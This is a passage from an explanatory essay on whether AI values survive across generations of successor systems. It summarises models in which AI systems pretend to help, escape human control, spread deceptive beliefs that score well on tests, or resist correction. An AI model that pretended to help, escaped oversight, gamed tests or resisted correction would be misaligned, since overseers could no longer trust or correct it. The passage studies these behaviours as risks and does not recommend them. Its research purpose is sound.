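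Breeders can select only for what they can recognise. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao consider humans who cut the replication of AI systems they judge selfish. In their example, humans misjudge one system in ten. Really helping people reduces a system's offspring by 10%, pretending to help reduces them by 15%, and escaping human control reduces them by 20%. The table shows offspring relative to a system with none of these reductions and no penalty from humans.

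| Penalty | Selfish | Helpful | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Selection favours real help only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty does not deter selfishness. A harsher penalty hurts misjudged helpful systems so much that pretending becomes the better strategy, even though it takes more effort than helping. Better human judgement removes this upper limit. If humans misjudged only one system in 20, real help would remain the best strategy even under the harshest penalty.

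Lo and Zhao also find that when humans lose control of replication, the initial share of helpful behaviour makes no difference in the long run. If human support still rewards some helpfulness, the population converges to the level that selection favours, provided that some systems have that level. If selection favours no helpfulness, the least helpful type present takes over.

The change can be fast on a human timescale. Suppose that helpful systems produce 5% fewer successors than selfish ones, and that 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. The ratio of helpful to selfish systems then falls to 8% of its starting value within one human generation and to 0.6% within two. This happens even though both types pass on their behaviour without copying errors. A population with no selfish systems would stay helpful, but if one system in a million were selfish at the start, selfish systems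 would make up half the population after about 270 AI generations.

Human support may stop rewarding helpfulness even if nobody decides that it should. In the earlier example, helping insures AI systems against shared failures, which occur in 2% of generations, and carries a 10% penalty. The incentive to help disappears once the systems' own capacity to recover reaches about a fifth of what humans provide, even if human judgement is perfect. Judging AI systems also takes effort but benefits everyone, and if the benefits are shared equally, the people who make the effort eventually disappear from the model's human population. Lo and Zhao regard these thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the parameters are hard to estimate.

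In Eicher's simulations, new variation tended to improve test scores. Under the strongest selection, random mutation of the models' beliefs raised the average score from 0.70 to 0.96. But the beliefs' average value to the world stayed slightly below zero, and was a little lower under strong selection than under weak selection. When each question also triggered groups of similar beliefs, the score reached 0.99. Eicher suggests that beliefs with poor scores can then spread alongside similar beliefs that the test rewards, much as a harmful gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one.

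Each remedy had a drawback when used alone. An evaluator that became better at recognising true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered test scores, which would deter any developer who competes on them. Questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered the average true value. Using both remedies with mutation reduced deception by 8.7 points and raised true value without lowering test scores.

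### Systems that want to correct themselves

Values could also last because designers actively maintain them. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who argues that an agent generally prefers to build others with the same preferences. If its preferences are a distorted version of its overseer's, the distortion persists or grows. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it understands those preferences imperfectly, it knows that the overseer would want it to understand them better.

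Dearnaley, a writer on AI alignment, extends this to any capable system that starts within the basin of attraction around human values. *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* treats misalignment as a design flaw. Dearnaley argues that evolution gives living things interests of their own, while a constructed object has only the purpose its makers intended, even if the maker is an AI that people built. A system that accepted this argument would regard any departure from human values as a fault to repair, and each designer in a chain of such systems would try to keep copying errors small.

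Dearnaley's *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* sets out what such a system needs. It must be willing to change its goals, and it cannot judge the change by its present goals, since any replacement would fail by that standard. It must understand what people want and care about it. Its corrections must also bring it closer to human values on balance, which would take difficult research in the study of people and in AI engineering. Dearnaley sees a particular risk in systems that learn to reason from human writing, because they may think of themselves as humans do, as beings with interests of their own, and so miss the step on which the argument depends.

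The earlier calculation for single components, with one rate of loss and one of repair, also works for whole systems. Let e be the probability that a faithful system has an unfaithful successor, and r the probability that an unfaithful system has a faithful one. If F is the faithful share of the population, each generation loses eF and regains r(1 − F). Without selection, the two balance at

F = r/(r + e).

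In Eigen's terms, r is the rate of back mutation. r has to exceed e for most systems to be faithful. A reply to *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* sets a similar condition, that the system should eliminate mistakes faster than it introduces them.

Selection changes the balance. The table shows the long-run faithful share when e is 1%.

| Repair rate r | Faithful systems reproduce 10% more slowly | No selection | Faithful systems reproduce 10% faster |
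|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 89% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 74% | 91% | 95% |

Repair adds little when selection already protects faithful systems, but when selection works against them, only frequent repair keeps them in the majority. In that case, a repair rate of 1% keeps only 9% of systems faithful, compared with 50% when selection is neutral.

People can also contribute to r. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract way of thinking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find what is wrong and fix it. An AI system that resists correction has reasons to interfere with this work, which would lower r when repair is most needed.

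### Errors that a system cannot see

The formula gives every unfaithful system the same chance of repair, although a system whose values have changed has to notice the fault itself. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI will fix what it currently considers a flaw. Some people wish they were kinder and try to become so, but other minds need not do the same. An AI that does not already want to pursue humane values is very unlikely to start wanting to. Dearnaley accepts part of this, and places an AI with no interest in what people want outside the basin.

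The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely a system is to end up outside. Suppose that 1% of faithful systems' successors have a minor flaw. Of the successors of flawed systems, 10% are faithful again, but 1% no longer attempt repair, and their lines never recover. The faithful share would fall to one half after about 730 generations, compared with 69 without any repair. Repair slows the loss, but the share still goes to zero unless something outside the line, such as a preserved older system or a human developer, can restore it.

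The distinction also affects how much a successor has to inherit. A system that had lost the human dislike of repetition could discover the loss by asking people what they want, provided it still cared about that. If it no longer cared, it could learn of the loss and do nothing about it. If every other value can be recovered this way, concern for what people want is the only one that must survive every step. At an error rate of 0.001, as in Clark's calculation, each successor has a 99.9% chance of inheriting that concern, so a long enough chain would still lose it without selection or outside help.

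Asking people works only if their answers remain a reliable guide. Another reply to *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* points out that AI systems would help shape the society in which later generations grow up. Each change might seem reasonable to people at the time, yet together the changes could lead to an outcome that people today would reject. A corrigible system would go along with its overseers, because none of them would ask it to reverse the changes.

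Existing theory does not settle how long such a concern would last. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites proofs that certain idealised agents preserve their goals when they modify themselves. Goal preservation would protect a distorted goal as well as a good one. The survey also warns that a revised system may relax its criteria for accepting further changes, so developers have to recheck any guarantee after each revision. It leaves open whether safeguards would hold over long series of updates in systems based on language models.
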